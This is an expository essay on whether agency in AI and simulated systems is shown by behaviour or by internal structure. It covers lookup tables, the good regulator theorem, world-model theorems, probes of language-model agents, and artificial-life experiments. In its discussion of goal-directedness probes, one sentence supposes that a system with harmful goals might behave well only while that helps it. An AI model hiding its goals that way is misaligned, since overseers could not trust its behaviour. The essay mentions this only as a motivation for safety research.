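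## Does behaviour settle the matter, or inner structure?

Suppose a program steers a robot mouse through a maze for 20 steps. At each step it smells cheese on its left or its right, updates its estimate of where the cheese is, works out where each move would lead and picks the best one. Running the program on every possible sequence of smells and recording its moves would produce a lookup table with 2,097,150 rows, one for each sequence of up to 20 smells. A second mouse that only looks up its moves in this table would behave exactly like the first, without estimating where the cheese is or comparing moves.

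A behavioural definition must treat the two mice alike. MEG, for example, depends only on the probabilities of their moves. Someone who thinks agency requires a certain inner process can call the planner an agent and the table a record of what an agent did.

Examining internal structure doesn't necessarily distinguish the planner from the table mouse. If the planner passes Biehl and Virgo's test for consistent beliefs, the table mouse does too. The mouse's internal state is the list of smells so far, and the observer can assign each list the belief the planner would have reached from it.

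### The agent structure problem

In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair (2024) asks under what conditions agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. Behaviour is agent-like if it steers the world toward a specific target that the world wouldn't otherwise have reached. The paper's working hypothesis is that agent-like structure has three parts: a world model that improves with observation, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values that ranks those results.

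Altair's approach is to run a large class of policies in many environments, discard the policies that perform badly and examine the internal structure of the rest. The environments have to be varied. If they are all mazes without loops, a policy can always get out by following the left-hand wall, without a map.

Lookup tables pass this filter, because a table can copy any successful policy. Altair suggests two ways to exclude them. One is to limit the length of a policy's description. The mouse's table doubles in size with each extra step, so a table for 100 steps would need about $2.5\times10^{30}$ rows, while the planning program could stay much the same length. The limit can't be too strict, or it would exclude the planners too. The other is to add environments for which the table has no rows.

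The hoped-for theorem would give the minimum amount of agent structure a policy must have, based on its size, running time and performance. Nobody has proved it, and *Agent structure problem*, a wiki page on the question, calls it a "pre-formal conjecture". Altair would be just as interested in a disproof, meaning a policy that performs well in a wide range of environments without any agent structure. Ruling out lookup tables is probably easier than ruling out collections of simple rules, like the one for following walls, because such a collection can be shorter than a planner and still do well in most environments.

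Another defence of the link between behaviour and structure is based on where the table came from. Someone had to run the planner to fill it in, so a planner is part of the table's history, much as a training process is part of a frozen policy's. This history may explain why the table behaves so well, but the table still has no planner to use when the maze changes.

### Does every good regulator contain a model?

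The best-known attempt to get from behaviour to structure is the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to events in a system. The event $s$ and the response $r$ together determine an outcome $z$, and the regulator is optimal if the entropy of the outcome, $H(Z)$, is as low as possible. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator follows a fixed mapping from events to responses,

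$$r=h(s).$$

Suppose a heating system has to keep a room at 20 degrees. If it sometimes heats on cold days and sometimes does nothing, the room will end up at one temperature on some of those days and another on the rest. Always choosing the response that leads to the more common temperature would lower the entropy of the room's temperature, so the system isn't optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore mix responses only if they have the same outcome, and the simplest one doesn't mix them at all.

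Conant and Ashby interpreted the mapping $h$ as a model of the system and concluded that the brain must also model its environment. They acknowledged that some optimal regulators aren't models, but described these as unnecessarily complex. A larger problem is that their notion of a model requires very little. A paperweight that holds papers down in any wind responds to every event in the same way, and since a constant response is also a mapping, the paperweight would count as a model. The theorem also defines optimal regulation by how constant the outcome is, not by whether it is the desired one, so a heating system that always kept the room at −10 degrees would count as optimal.

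Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objected that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it has nothing to reconstruct. In his repaired version, the regulator first receives evidence about the system and stores a summary of it. Then it learns which task it faces and has to act on the summary.

For example, a mouse might sniff for cheese in the evening and act in the morning. If its only task is to go to the likelier side, it needs to remember only "left", whether the probability of cheese on the left is 0.65 or 0.8. But if it might have to decide whether to make a long trip that is worthwhile only when that probability is above 0.7, it has to remember whether the probability was 0.65 or 0.8. Wentworth proved that if the possible tasks are varied enough to make every such difference matter, the smallest sufficient summary is equivalent to the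 full set of probabilities that Bayes' rule gives.

This result concerns what a system stores, but it assumes that memory use is penalised. The table mouse keeps every smell it has received, so the result doesn't apply to it. Even a system that stores the right probabilities might look up its action in a table, so the theorem shows that it has a world model, but not that it plans.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* needs fewer assumptions because it changes what having a model means. An observer chooses a set of good joint states of the system and its environment. The system is a good regulator if some non-empty set $R$ of these joint states is closed, meaning that once the two are in $R$ they never leave it. When the system is in state $x$, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states

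$$\psi(x)=\{y : (x,y)\in R\}.$$

The theorem shows that these beliefs always change consistently with what the system senses, and that they always imply that its goal is met.

Suppose a thermostat's heater warms the room by one degree per step when on, and the room cools by one degree per step when the heater is off. After each step, the thermostat turns the heater on if the room is below 20 degrees and off otherwise. The good states are those from 18 to 22 degrees. The pairs "on, 19" and "off, 20" lead to each other, so they form a closed set. This set and the largest closed set both give allowed interpretations of the thermostat's beliefs. Under the first, it believes that the room is at 19 degrees when the heater is on and at 20 when it is off. Under the second, it believes only that the room is at 18 to 21 degrees when the heater is on and at 19 to 22 when it is off.

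Under this theorem, a doorstop also has a model, but the paper calls it trivial because the doorstop has only one state and its belief never changes. The theorem holds for every good regulator, including the planner and the lookup table, partly because it requires so little of their internal structure.

### Coping with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider a stronger kind of success, in which a system keeps making good decisions after someone intervenes on its environment. They prove that if a system would make the best decision after every intervention in a large class, an observer can work out from its decisions which variables cause which, and with what probabilities. This holds for almost all environments in which the decision doesn't affect the variables that matter, as when someone makes a prediction or diagnosis.

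The proof works by finding the point where the best decision changes. Suppose a walker gains 1 by carrying an umbrella in the rain, loses 1 by carrying it in the dry, and gets 0 without it. The walker should carry it when the probability of rain is above one half. Now suppose someone makes it rain with a known probability $q$ and otherwise leaves the weather alone. If the natural probability of rain is $p$, the total probability of rain is $q+(1-q)p$. If the walker starts carrying the umbrella when $q$ passes 0.375, we can infer that $p$ is 0.2.

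The same approach can reveal causal direction. Someone who calls the fire brigade when they see smoke, but not when a smoke machine is running, is treating smoke as an effect of fire. If the decisions are only nearly optimal, the observer recovers an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to the loss of utility when that loss is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions after such interventions.

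This fits Kenton and colleagues' definition of agents as systems that adapt when the consequences of their actions change. But the observer recovers the model from a family of policies, one for each intervention. If engineers retrained a system after each change, the causal knowledge might belong to the training process rather than to any one of the resulting policies.

### Do general agents contain world models?

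In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goal. They assume that the environment has unchanging rules and finitely many states, and that the agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

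A bounded agent is a policy that takes a goal as well as a history and does nearly as well as possible on every goal up to depth $n$. If $\delta$ is its failure rate, then

$$P(\text{success}\mid\pi)\ \ge\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\text{success}\mid\pi').$$

The definition doesn't require the policy to be rational or to have been trained in a particular way, though the main theorem requires it to be deterministic.

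To extract a world model, an observer offers the agent a choice between two goals that can't both be met. For example, the mouse on ice has a 0.75 probability of sliding to the side it chooses. It must try to go right ten times, returning to the middle after each attempt. One goal is to end up on the right at most $r$ times, and the other is to end up there more than $r$ times. The mouse's actions reveal which goal it is pursuing.

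| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ | Chance of more than $r$ | Better goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.78 | More than $r$ |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.53 | More than $r$ |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.24 | At most $r$ |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.06 | At most $r$ |

A perfect agent switches goals at $r=8$. From this alone, the observer can tell that the probability of sliding to the chosen side is between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 attempts, the agent switches at 75, which narrows the range to between 0.744 and 0.754. An imperfect agent's switch gives a less precise estimate. With a failure rate of 10 per cent, the mouse could switch at 7, because 0.474 is just over 90 per cent of 0.526.

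Richens and colleagues prove that for any transition with true probability $P$, the observer's estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the mouse on ice, this gives the following limits on the error:

| Failure rate | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.19 |

Even an agent with a high failure rate therefore reveals an accurate model if it can pursue deep enough goals. But an agent can be competent without knowing much about rare events. At depth 100 and a failure rate of 10 per cent, the estimate for an event with probability 0.001 can be off by nearly 0.005, about five times the probability.

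The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. If a mouse cares only about where its next move takes it, its choice shows whether going left or right is more likely to take it where it wants to go, but not how likely either is. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for all such goals without its policy placing any limit on the individual probabilities.

They tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to make the agents more competent. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals, at roughly the $1/\sqrt n$ rate suggested by the theorem. This suggests that good average performance may be enough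 to recover the model, at least in a small environment.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to policies that act partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully see. It also points out that the goals in the original proof require the agent to tell which of two events is more likely when it moves at random, not to move around intelligently. So the theorem's core test is closer to a test of knowledge than of planning.

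The word "contain" in the title means the model can be recovered from the policy. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they don't show that the agent plans with the model, and they make no claim about what it knows in any deeper sense. A table with a row for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem as well as a planner does. Its rows jointly determine the transition probabilities, although looking up an action never involves those probabilities. Because a network's internal activity produces its policy, the information must be somewhere inside the network, but it could be spread out in a form that no part of the network uses as a model.

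The two results also differ in how much knowledge they imply, because an agent needs to know more to cope with changed environments than to cope with new goals. If two features of the environment always change together, an agent can achieve any goal without knowing which one causes the other. It needs to know this only if someone might intervene on one of them.

### Evidence from language models

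A language model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use it. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the goal-directedness of large language models*, try to separate the two. As Rajcic and Søgaard describe the method, it measures a model's abilities in controlled settings, works out the best behaviour possible with those abilities, and compares that with what the model does. Suppose a model finds the right block 90 per cent of the time and places a block correctly 90 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, it should manage both 81 per cent of the time. If it manages only 50 per cent, lack of ability doesn't explain the gap. This method improves on counting successes, but it still tests only behaviour, so a lookup table that reproduced the model's behaviour would get the same result.

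Other researchers examine a network's internal structure. They use a probe, a small program trained to predict some fact about the world from the network's activations, the numbers the network computes while running. Researchers have used probes to recover the positions of the pieces in networks that play board games. They then alter the activations that represent a piece and check whether the network plays as if the piece had moved.

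*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests of language-model agents with probes of their activations. The probes recover an agent's beliefs about its own position and the goal's location, as well as plans several steps long. Researchers can then judge the agent's moves by its own beliefs. An agent that walks away from the goal may have no interest in it, or it may be walking straight to where it wrongly believes the goal is. The paper also argues that looking inside matters for safety, because a system with harmful goals might behave well for as long as that helps it.

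A successful probe doesn't prove that the network has a model. Richens and colleagues note that the probe learns too, so the model may be partly in the probe. A powerful enough probe could work out the mouse's position from the table mouse's list of smells. Altering the activations is a better check, but they warn that it can be circular. A network that responds sensibly to such alterations is already coping with changed conditions, which by Richens and Everitt's theorem almost amounts to having a causal model. This is a good reason not to assume that the network will respond sensibly, but the check isn't circular if the experimenter observes the response instead of assuming it.

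### Do both methods assume what they measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that behavioural measures show only how well a system fits a modelling framework. They make the same objection to probes. Probing for goals means assuming that a goal corresponds to some identifiable state inside the system.

They give two reasons to doubt that goals have a recognisable inner form. First, different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. Second, part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that searches for cheese may represent only "something yellow". They also cite a study of mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task, which suggests that an animal can reach a goal without representing it.

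To test the idea, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, but the experiment is weak evidence for this. Sorting points into two groups is barely a goal, and the probes were given only the raw weights, not data from the networks as they ran. If the tasks required different rules, the weights must have differed in some relevant way, since they determine how each network sorts the points. The probes may have been unable to find the difference, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge.

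The probes in the language-model study do better because they read activations and test for specific things, such as a location. This counters the claim that there is nothing inside to find, but it doesn't address the complaint about assumptions, because the researchers had to decide in advance to look for a location. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful tools if researchers state their assumptions.

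### Same behaviour, different insides

The most direct test of whether structure matters is to build pairs of systems that behave identically in one set of conditions but work differently inside, and then change the conditions. For example, one could train a planner and a collection of simple rules until both solved the same thousand mazes, and then add loops, reverse the controls or move the cheese. *Behavior versus structure*, another page of the same wiki, predicts that agent-like behaviour will carry over to new conditions if it comes from agent-like structure, but not necessarily otherwise. If planners kept succeeding where the rule-based systems failed, knowing a system's structure would help to predict its behaviour in untested conditions.

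Someone who defines agency by behaviour could accept that result, since success in the new mazes is also behaviour. On this view, structure is evidence about behaviour nobody has seen yet. The two sides would then disagree very little in practice, because no test covers every situation a real system might meet.

They would still disagree about the complete lookup table, which matches the planner on every possible input for 20 steps. An experimenter can't tell the two mice apart by testing them in new mazes of that length, but can by changing their insides. If the experimenter replaces "cheese" with "water" in the planner's representation of its goal, all its later moves change to seek water. The table contains no representation of the goal, so the experimenter would have to work out the new moves and rewrite the rows one by one.

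## Testing the definitions on simulated systems

Simulated systems are useful for comparing these definitions because an experimenter can read every variable and repeat any intervention from exactly the same starting point, which is impossible with a real bacterium. In worlds like the Game of Life, the rules cover only cells and their neighbours, so anything agent-like that appears was not written into the rules. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend studying how goal-directedness emerges in simulations instead of relying only on explanations modelled on human beings.

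### One thermostat, five definitions

Suppose a room is too cold or too hot with equal probability. A thermostat decides whether to heat or cool, and it picks the right correction with probability 0.9. The right correction brings the room into the desired range with probability 0.8, and the wrong one does so with probability 0.2. The room therefore ends up in range with probability

$$0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74.$$

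To calculate the thermostat's MEG, let utility be 1 if the room ends up in range and 0 otherwise. The right correction has an expected utility of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.2, so the most random policies choose the right one with probability

$$\frac{e^{0.8\beta}}{e^{0.8\beta}+e^{0.2\beta}}.$$

This equals 0.9 when $\beta$ is about 3.66. Calculated as for the mouse, the thermostat's MEG is then

$$0.9\ln0.9+0.1\ln0.1-\ln0.5=0.37\text{ nats}.$$

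To calculate empowerment, we start with a cold room, where heating leads to the desired range with probability 0.8 and cooling with probability 0.2. The actions are most informative about the outcome when each is chosen half the time. The uncertainty about whether the room ends up in range is then 1 bit. Knowing the action reduces this to 0.72 bits, so the empowerment is 0.28 bits. The calculation for a hot room is the same.

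Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method requires scrambling the thermostat's reading. The thermostat then picks the right correction only half the time, so the chance of ending up in range falls from 0.74 to 0.5. LuValle and colleagues simulated a task of nearly the same form, in which a controller that did not use its sensor succeeded in 50.09 per cent of 100,000 trials.

The thermostat fails the adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues. If an experimenter reverses the heater's effect, the thermostat still turns the heater on in a cold room nine times in ten, and the chance that the temperature ends up in range drops to 0.26.

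A Markov blanket is easy to find. Suppose the thermostat's errors all come from its sensor, and an internal switch follows the sensor. Before the thermostat acts, the switch carries 0.53 bits of information about the room. Given the sensor reading, it carries no additional information, so the sensor is a blanket between the switch and the room. The same would be true of a display that shows "heat" or "cool" but isn't connected to a heater.

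The table adds this display as a third case and assumes that its room comes into range half the time by itself.

| Measure | Working thermostat | Thermostat with its heater reversed | Display with no heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEG toward being in range | 0.37 nats | 0.37 nats | 0 |
| Empowerment over being in range | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits | 0 |
| Effect of scrambling on the chance of being in range | Falls by 0.24 | Rises by 0.24 | None |
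| Rule changes when the effects of its actions change | No | No | No |
| Markov blanket | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdicts differ because the measures depend on different links between the room, the action and the result. Let $a$ be the probability that the thermostat picks the right correction and $r$ the probability that the right correction works, with the wrong one working with probability $1-r$. Scrambling then lowers the chance of success by

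$$\tfrac12(2a-1)(2r-1),$$

which depends on both links. MEG depends only on $a$, as long as the corrections make some difference, and empowerment depends only on $r$. If the thermostat chose its corrections by tossing a coin, its MEG would fall to zero but its empowerment would still be 0.28 bits. If the right correction always worked and the wrong one never did, its empowerment would rise to 1 bit and its MEG would stay at 0.37 nats.

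Only scrambling and the signed version of MEG separate the working thermostat from the reversed one, and both use a goal that the observer supplied. For scrambling, that goal is being in range. If success instead meant a predictable result, as in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition of viability by low entropy, scrambling would lower the viability of both thermostats by 0.17 bits, since an outcome with probability 0.26 is as predictable as one with probability 0.74.

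### What a glider can survive

Unlike the thermostat, a glider has no labelled sensor or action. Randall Beer analysed it using the ideas of the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who held that living things are autopoietic, or self-producing. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components that keep the network going. In a glider, the processes are the updates of individual cells. The glider includes the off cells around its five on cells, because the pattern would break up if they were on.

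In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Beer tested every possible state of the 24 cells that surround a glider, about 16.8 million for each of its two basic shapes. The wedge survived for one step in 72,440 of these cases (0.43 per cent), and the rocket in 22,496 (0.13 per cent). Beer sorted the survivable surroundings into six classes according to the state they leave the glider in. Two classes have no effect on it, while others change its direction. One class turns a wedge but destroys a rocket, so the result depends on both the glider's state and its surroundings.

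Beer placed a wedge in each of the 72,440 surroundings where it can survive one step, left the rest of the grid empty, and ran the simulation. Only 4,458 wedges survived a second step, and 2,241 lasted more than ten.

Beer suggests that a glider's organisation makes some surroundings "good" and others "bad" for it. The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo objects that self-production accounts only for the difference between survival and destruction, whereas an organism can be better or worse off and can act to stay within its limits. Beer answers that the surroundings a glider can survive also differ in value, because some leave it more vulnerable than others to what comes next. This is true, but it doesn't show that the glider does anything to avoid danger, since a cracked cup is also more vulnerable to the next knock.

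Beer and colleagues later derived the glider's survival limits from its own organisation, which they represented as a graph of 352 local processes and 5,912 dependencies. This is good evidence that a standard of survival can come from a system's structure instead of an outside list of requirements. They admit that part of the standard is still the observer's choice. They count a glider as destroyed after any disruption to its organisation, and the limits would change if they treated a glider that re-formed immediately as a survivor. They also note that the limits depend on an outer ring of cells that the glider can't sense, so it has no direct way to detect how close it is to destruction.

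Self-production is also too common to pick out agents. *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020) recounts Beer's finding that a glider, a blinker and a block all satisfy Maturana and Varela's conditions. A blinker is a line of three cells that flips back and forth, and a block is a square of four cells that never changes. A definition of agency that relied on those conditions alone would make the block an agent.

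### Patterns that survive obstacles

Because gliders are so fragile, *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2024) looked for patterns that could survive being disturbed. The researchers used Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life in which cells can be partly on. They designed one layer of the grid to hold fixed obstacles and used an automated search to find the rules and starting pattern for a second layer. A pattern in the second layer can detect an obstacle only by touch, when the obstacle disturbs the pattern's shape.

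The search repeatedly picked a target position, usually a little further away than any pattern had reached before. It then adjusted the rules and the starting pattern until a compact blob ended up near the target after 50 steps. Later targets lay among randomly placed obstacles. Hamon and colleagues then applied an "agency filter", which kept only patterns that stayed in one piece for longer than the training period without vanishing or spreading everywhere. A second filter required the pattern to move.

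| Result | Directed search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations run | About 117,000 | 117,000 |
| Moving patterns found | 486 | 30 |
| Moving patterns that survived more than 95% of obstacle tests | 261 | 20 |

The directed search kept 1,600 sets of rules and starting patterns, and 30 per cent of these produced moving patterns. The random search's success rate was 0.03 per cent, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the directed search ran many simulations to produce each set it kept. With equal numbers of simulations, the directed search found about 16 times as many moving patterns as the random search. A larger share of the random search's moving patterns were robust (20 of 30, compared with 261 of 486), but 30 is a small sample.

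The ten best patterns from the directed search did well in conditions not used in training. They nearly always survived in grids with up to 48 obstacles and kept their shape when only a random selection of cells updated at each step. Fast-moving obstacles were more dangerous.

These patterns recover from damage and change direction without any central controller, so they are closer to being agents than a glider is. But reaching a target was the search's goal. The target was never on the grid, so a finished pattern couldn't respond if someone moved it. By the reasoning of Kenton and colleagues, the better candidate for an agent that pursues the target is the search together with the patterns it produced. A pattern by itself is at most a candidate for an agent that pursues its own survival. Testing whether it does would require changing the effects of its movements and checking whether it compensates.

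### Programs that copy themselves

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a "soup" of $2^{17}$, or 131,072, short programs, each initially made of 64 random bytes. In their language, BFF, ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions that move, change or copy data, and a zero byte is used to end loops. At each step, the computer joined two random programs end to end, ran the result and separated them again. The programs could overwrite themselves and each other. The researchers did not use a search to select patterns or reward programs for anything they did.

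In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected a takeover by a measure they call high-order entropy,

$$\text{entropy of single bytes}-\frac{\text{compressed size}}{\text{length}}.$$

The measure is near zero for random bytes, which don't compress, and high for a soup full of copies of one program whose bytes are varied. The researchers also attached an invisible tag to every byte, which let them find when and where one replicator first appeared. They concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves. In SUBLEQ, another minimal language, replicators are possible but none arose. The shortest known hand-written replicators for such languages are considerably longer than those that arose in the other languages.

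Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a team that includes some of the same researchers, revised the explanation in *BFF* after building a test for individual replicators. The test runs a program next to random bytes, takes the copy it makes, and repeats this for five generations in several separate lines of descent. A program passes if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are copied reliably. With this test, the researchers could count replicators that appear and die out, which the earlier measure would miss, and check how quickly replicators appear among programs that never interact.

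| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Interacting programs in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes in the proportions that the soup writes | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, with instructions half the time | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful byte added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Interaction therefore isn't an especially good way to find the first replicator, though the comparison depends on choosing the right mixture of bytes. The result still holds when each byte changes with a probability of only 1 in 200 per round. The best mixture then needs 1.9 million programs, compared with 950 million when all bytes are equally likely. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), Koza had already noticed that random search could find self-replicating programs in Lisp.

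The takeover does require interaction. When Knierim and colleagues stopped programs from building up long sequences out of pieces copied earlier, replicators still appeared but didn't spread. The first study's evidence that replicators had appeared was actually evidence that they had spread. Researchers looking for the emergence of agents could make the same mistake if they measure how a whole population changes and draw conclusions about its members.

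The results also depend on how much the experimenters build into the rules. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that BFF programs run on a fixed interpreter. In Nils Barricelli's much earlier simulations, self-replicating structures emerged in worlds where the choice of "norms" defined the interactions themselves. BFF has an instruction for copying a byte, which makes copying a whole program much easier. Knierim and colleagues found that replicators can still arise, though much more slowly, when copying is forbidden and programs can only raise or lower byte values.

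Self-replication is weak evidence of agency. A replicator copies itself over whatever program it meets, and the simplest ones ignore that program's contents. If an experimenter swapped the meanings of two of the instructions a replicator uses, the replicator would probably stop working. New replicators that suited the changed language might then arise and spread, in which case the soup as a whole would pass something like the adaptation test even though its individual programs would fail it.

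### What a fair test needs

A test of rival definitions needs both positive and negative cases, and the most useful negative cases almost qualify. Knierim and colleagues found a program that fills most of its 64 bytes with two alternating values and shifts itself by two places each time it runs. It soon destroys its own copying code, yet 56 of its bytes still match, well above the threshold of 48. The block is a similar near miss for self-production. Null systems are also useful negative cases. LuValle and colleagues included a rule that turns every cell off, one that leaves every cell unchanged, and one that shifts the whole pattern sideways. Their measure of coupling was correctly zero for all three.

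Every definition also has to be applied to the same variables. In the thermostat example, empowerment is 0.28 bits if the calculation includes whether the room is cold or hot. If it omits this, heating and cooling each bring the room into range half the time, and empowerment is zero. Someone who calculated MEG with one set of variables and empowerment with another could find a disagreement caused by the choice of variables rather than by the definitions.

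A test should also allow the measures to disagree. Tsiokos varied the damage to a simulated system and the cost of repair, and found that the system's ability to stay in a safe condition disappeared at the same point as its empowerment. But some of this agreement was guaranteed, because the preprint sets empowerment to zero whenever there is no condition in which the system can stay safe. Tsiokos's matched comparisons are more informative. Removing the system's ability to repair itself left it with no way to stay safe, while making the order of its moves irrelevant reduced its empowerment but not its ability to stay safe.

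Experimenters should fix the criterion before they see the results. Otherwise they can move a threshold until the expected systems pass. Knierim and colleagues call their threshold of 48 somewhat arbitrary, but they report that any threshold above about 20 gives similar results, which is a reasonable substitute for fixing the threshold in advance. LuValle and colleagues say they did not preregister their study, and they recommend that anyone who uses data to choose a boundary evaluate it on new data.

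The most informative part of a test would be a disturbance for which two definitions lead to different predictions. Suppose we add a second thermostat that behaves like the first but tracks its results and revises its rule. Before any disturbance, both have an MEG of 0.37 nats. If we took this to mean that both have the goal of keeping the room in range, we would expect both to recover after someone reverses the heater. Under the adaptation test, we would instead expect the fixed thermostat to stay at a success rate of 0.26 and the learner to return to 0.74.

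A fair test would also include a disturbance whose effect the other side could predict wrongly. If the room starts to be cold 90 per cent of the time instead of half the time, the fixed thermostat will still succeed with probability 0.74, because it is as likely to respond correctly to cold as to heat. An observer who attributes the goal to it would predict this, but someone who took its failure on the adaptation test to mean that it couldn't cope with any change would not.

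### Choosing the cases without a circle

Testing a definition of agency on known agents requires already knowing which systems are agents, which is what the definition was supposed to establish. The Lenia study has this circularity. Hamon and colleagues call a pattern an agent if it passes their filter for staying in one piece, then use the same filter to decide whether it has survived a disturbance. Their results are good evidence that the patterns hold together, but they can't show that holding together is a sign of agency.

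One solution is to treat the first set of cases as provisional. Early thermometer makers could rely only on what felt hot or cold, but they later trusted the instruments over their own hands. Lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in ice and cold to one that has been in a hot bath, while a thermometer gives one reading. Trusting the instruments worked because different thermometers largely agreed. The measures of agency don't yet agree even about a thermostat, so it is too early to use any of them to overrule common judgement.

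Researchers can also label the systems by how they were built. An experimenter who writes one program that plans and another that looks up its moves knows which is which without having to decide whether either is an agent. A definition that reliably separated the two kinds, in systems its authors hadn't seen, would have passed a real test, but the test would show only that it can detect planning. Someone who thinks that a bacterium is an agent could reply that agency doesn't require planning.

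The experimenters could also drop the labels and compare the definitions only by how well they predict the effects of disturbances. This avoids the circularity most completely and is probably the best option for systems that nobody has classified. But it isn't neutral between theories of agency. Dennett would accept predictions as the test of a definition, while someone who thinks agency depends on self-maintenance might accept every prediction and still deny that the thermostat is an agent.

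Finding the test cases automatically would at least stop researchers from picking the ones that suit them. Biehl thinks that Beer's account of the glider could become an automatic way to identify self-producing patterns. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, Beer has already followed how gliders arise, persist and break up in random starting grids. An automatic search still needs a rule for what to look for, and a search for self-producing patterns would find the block as well as the glider.
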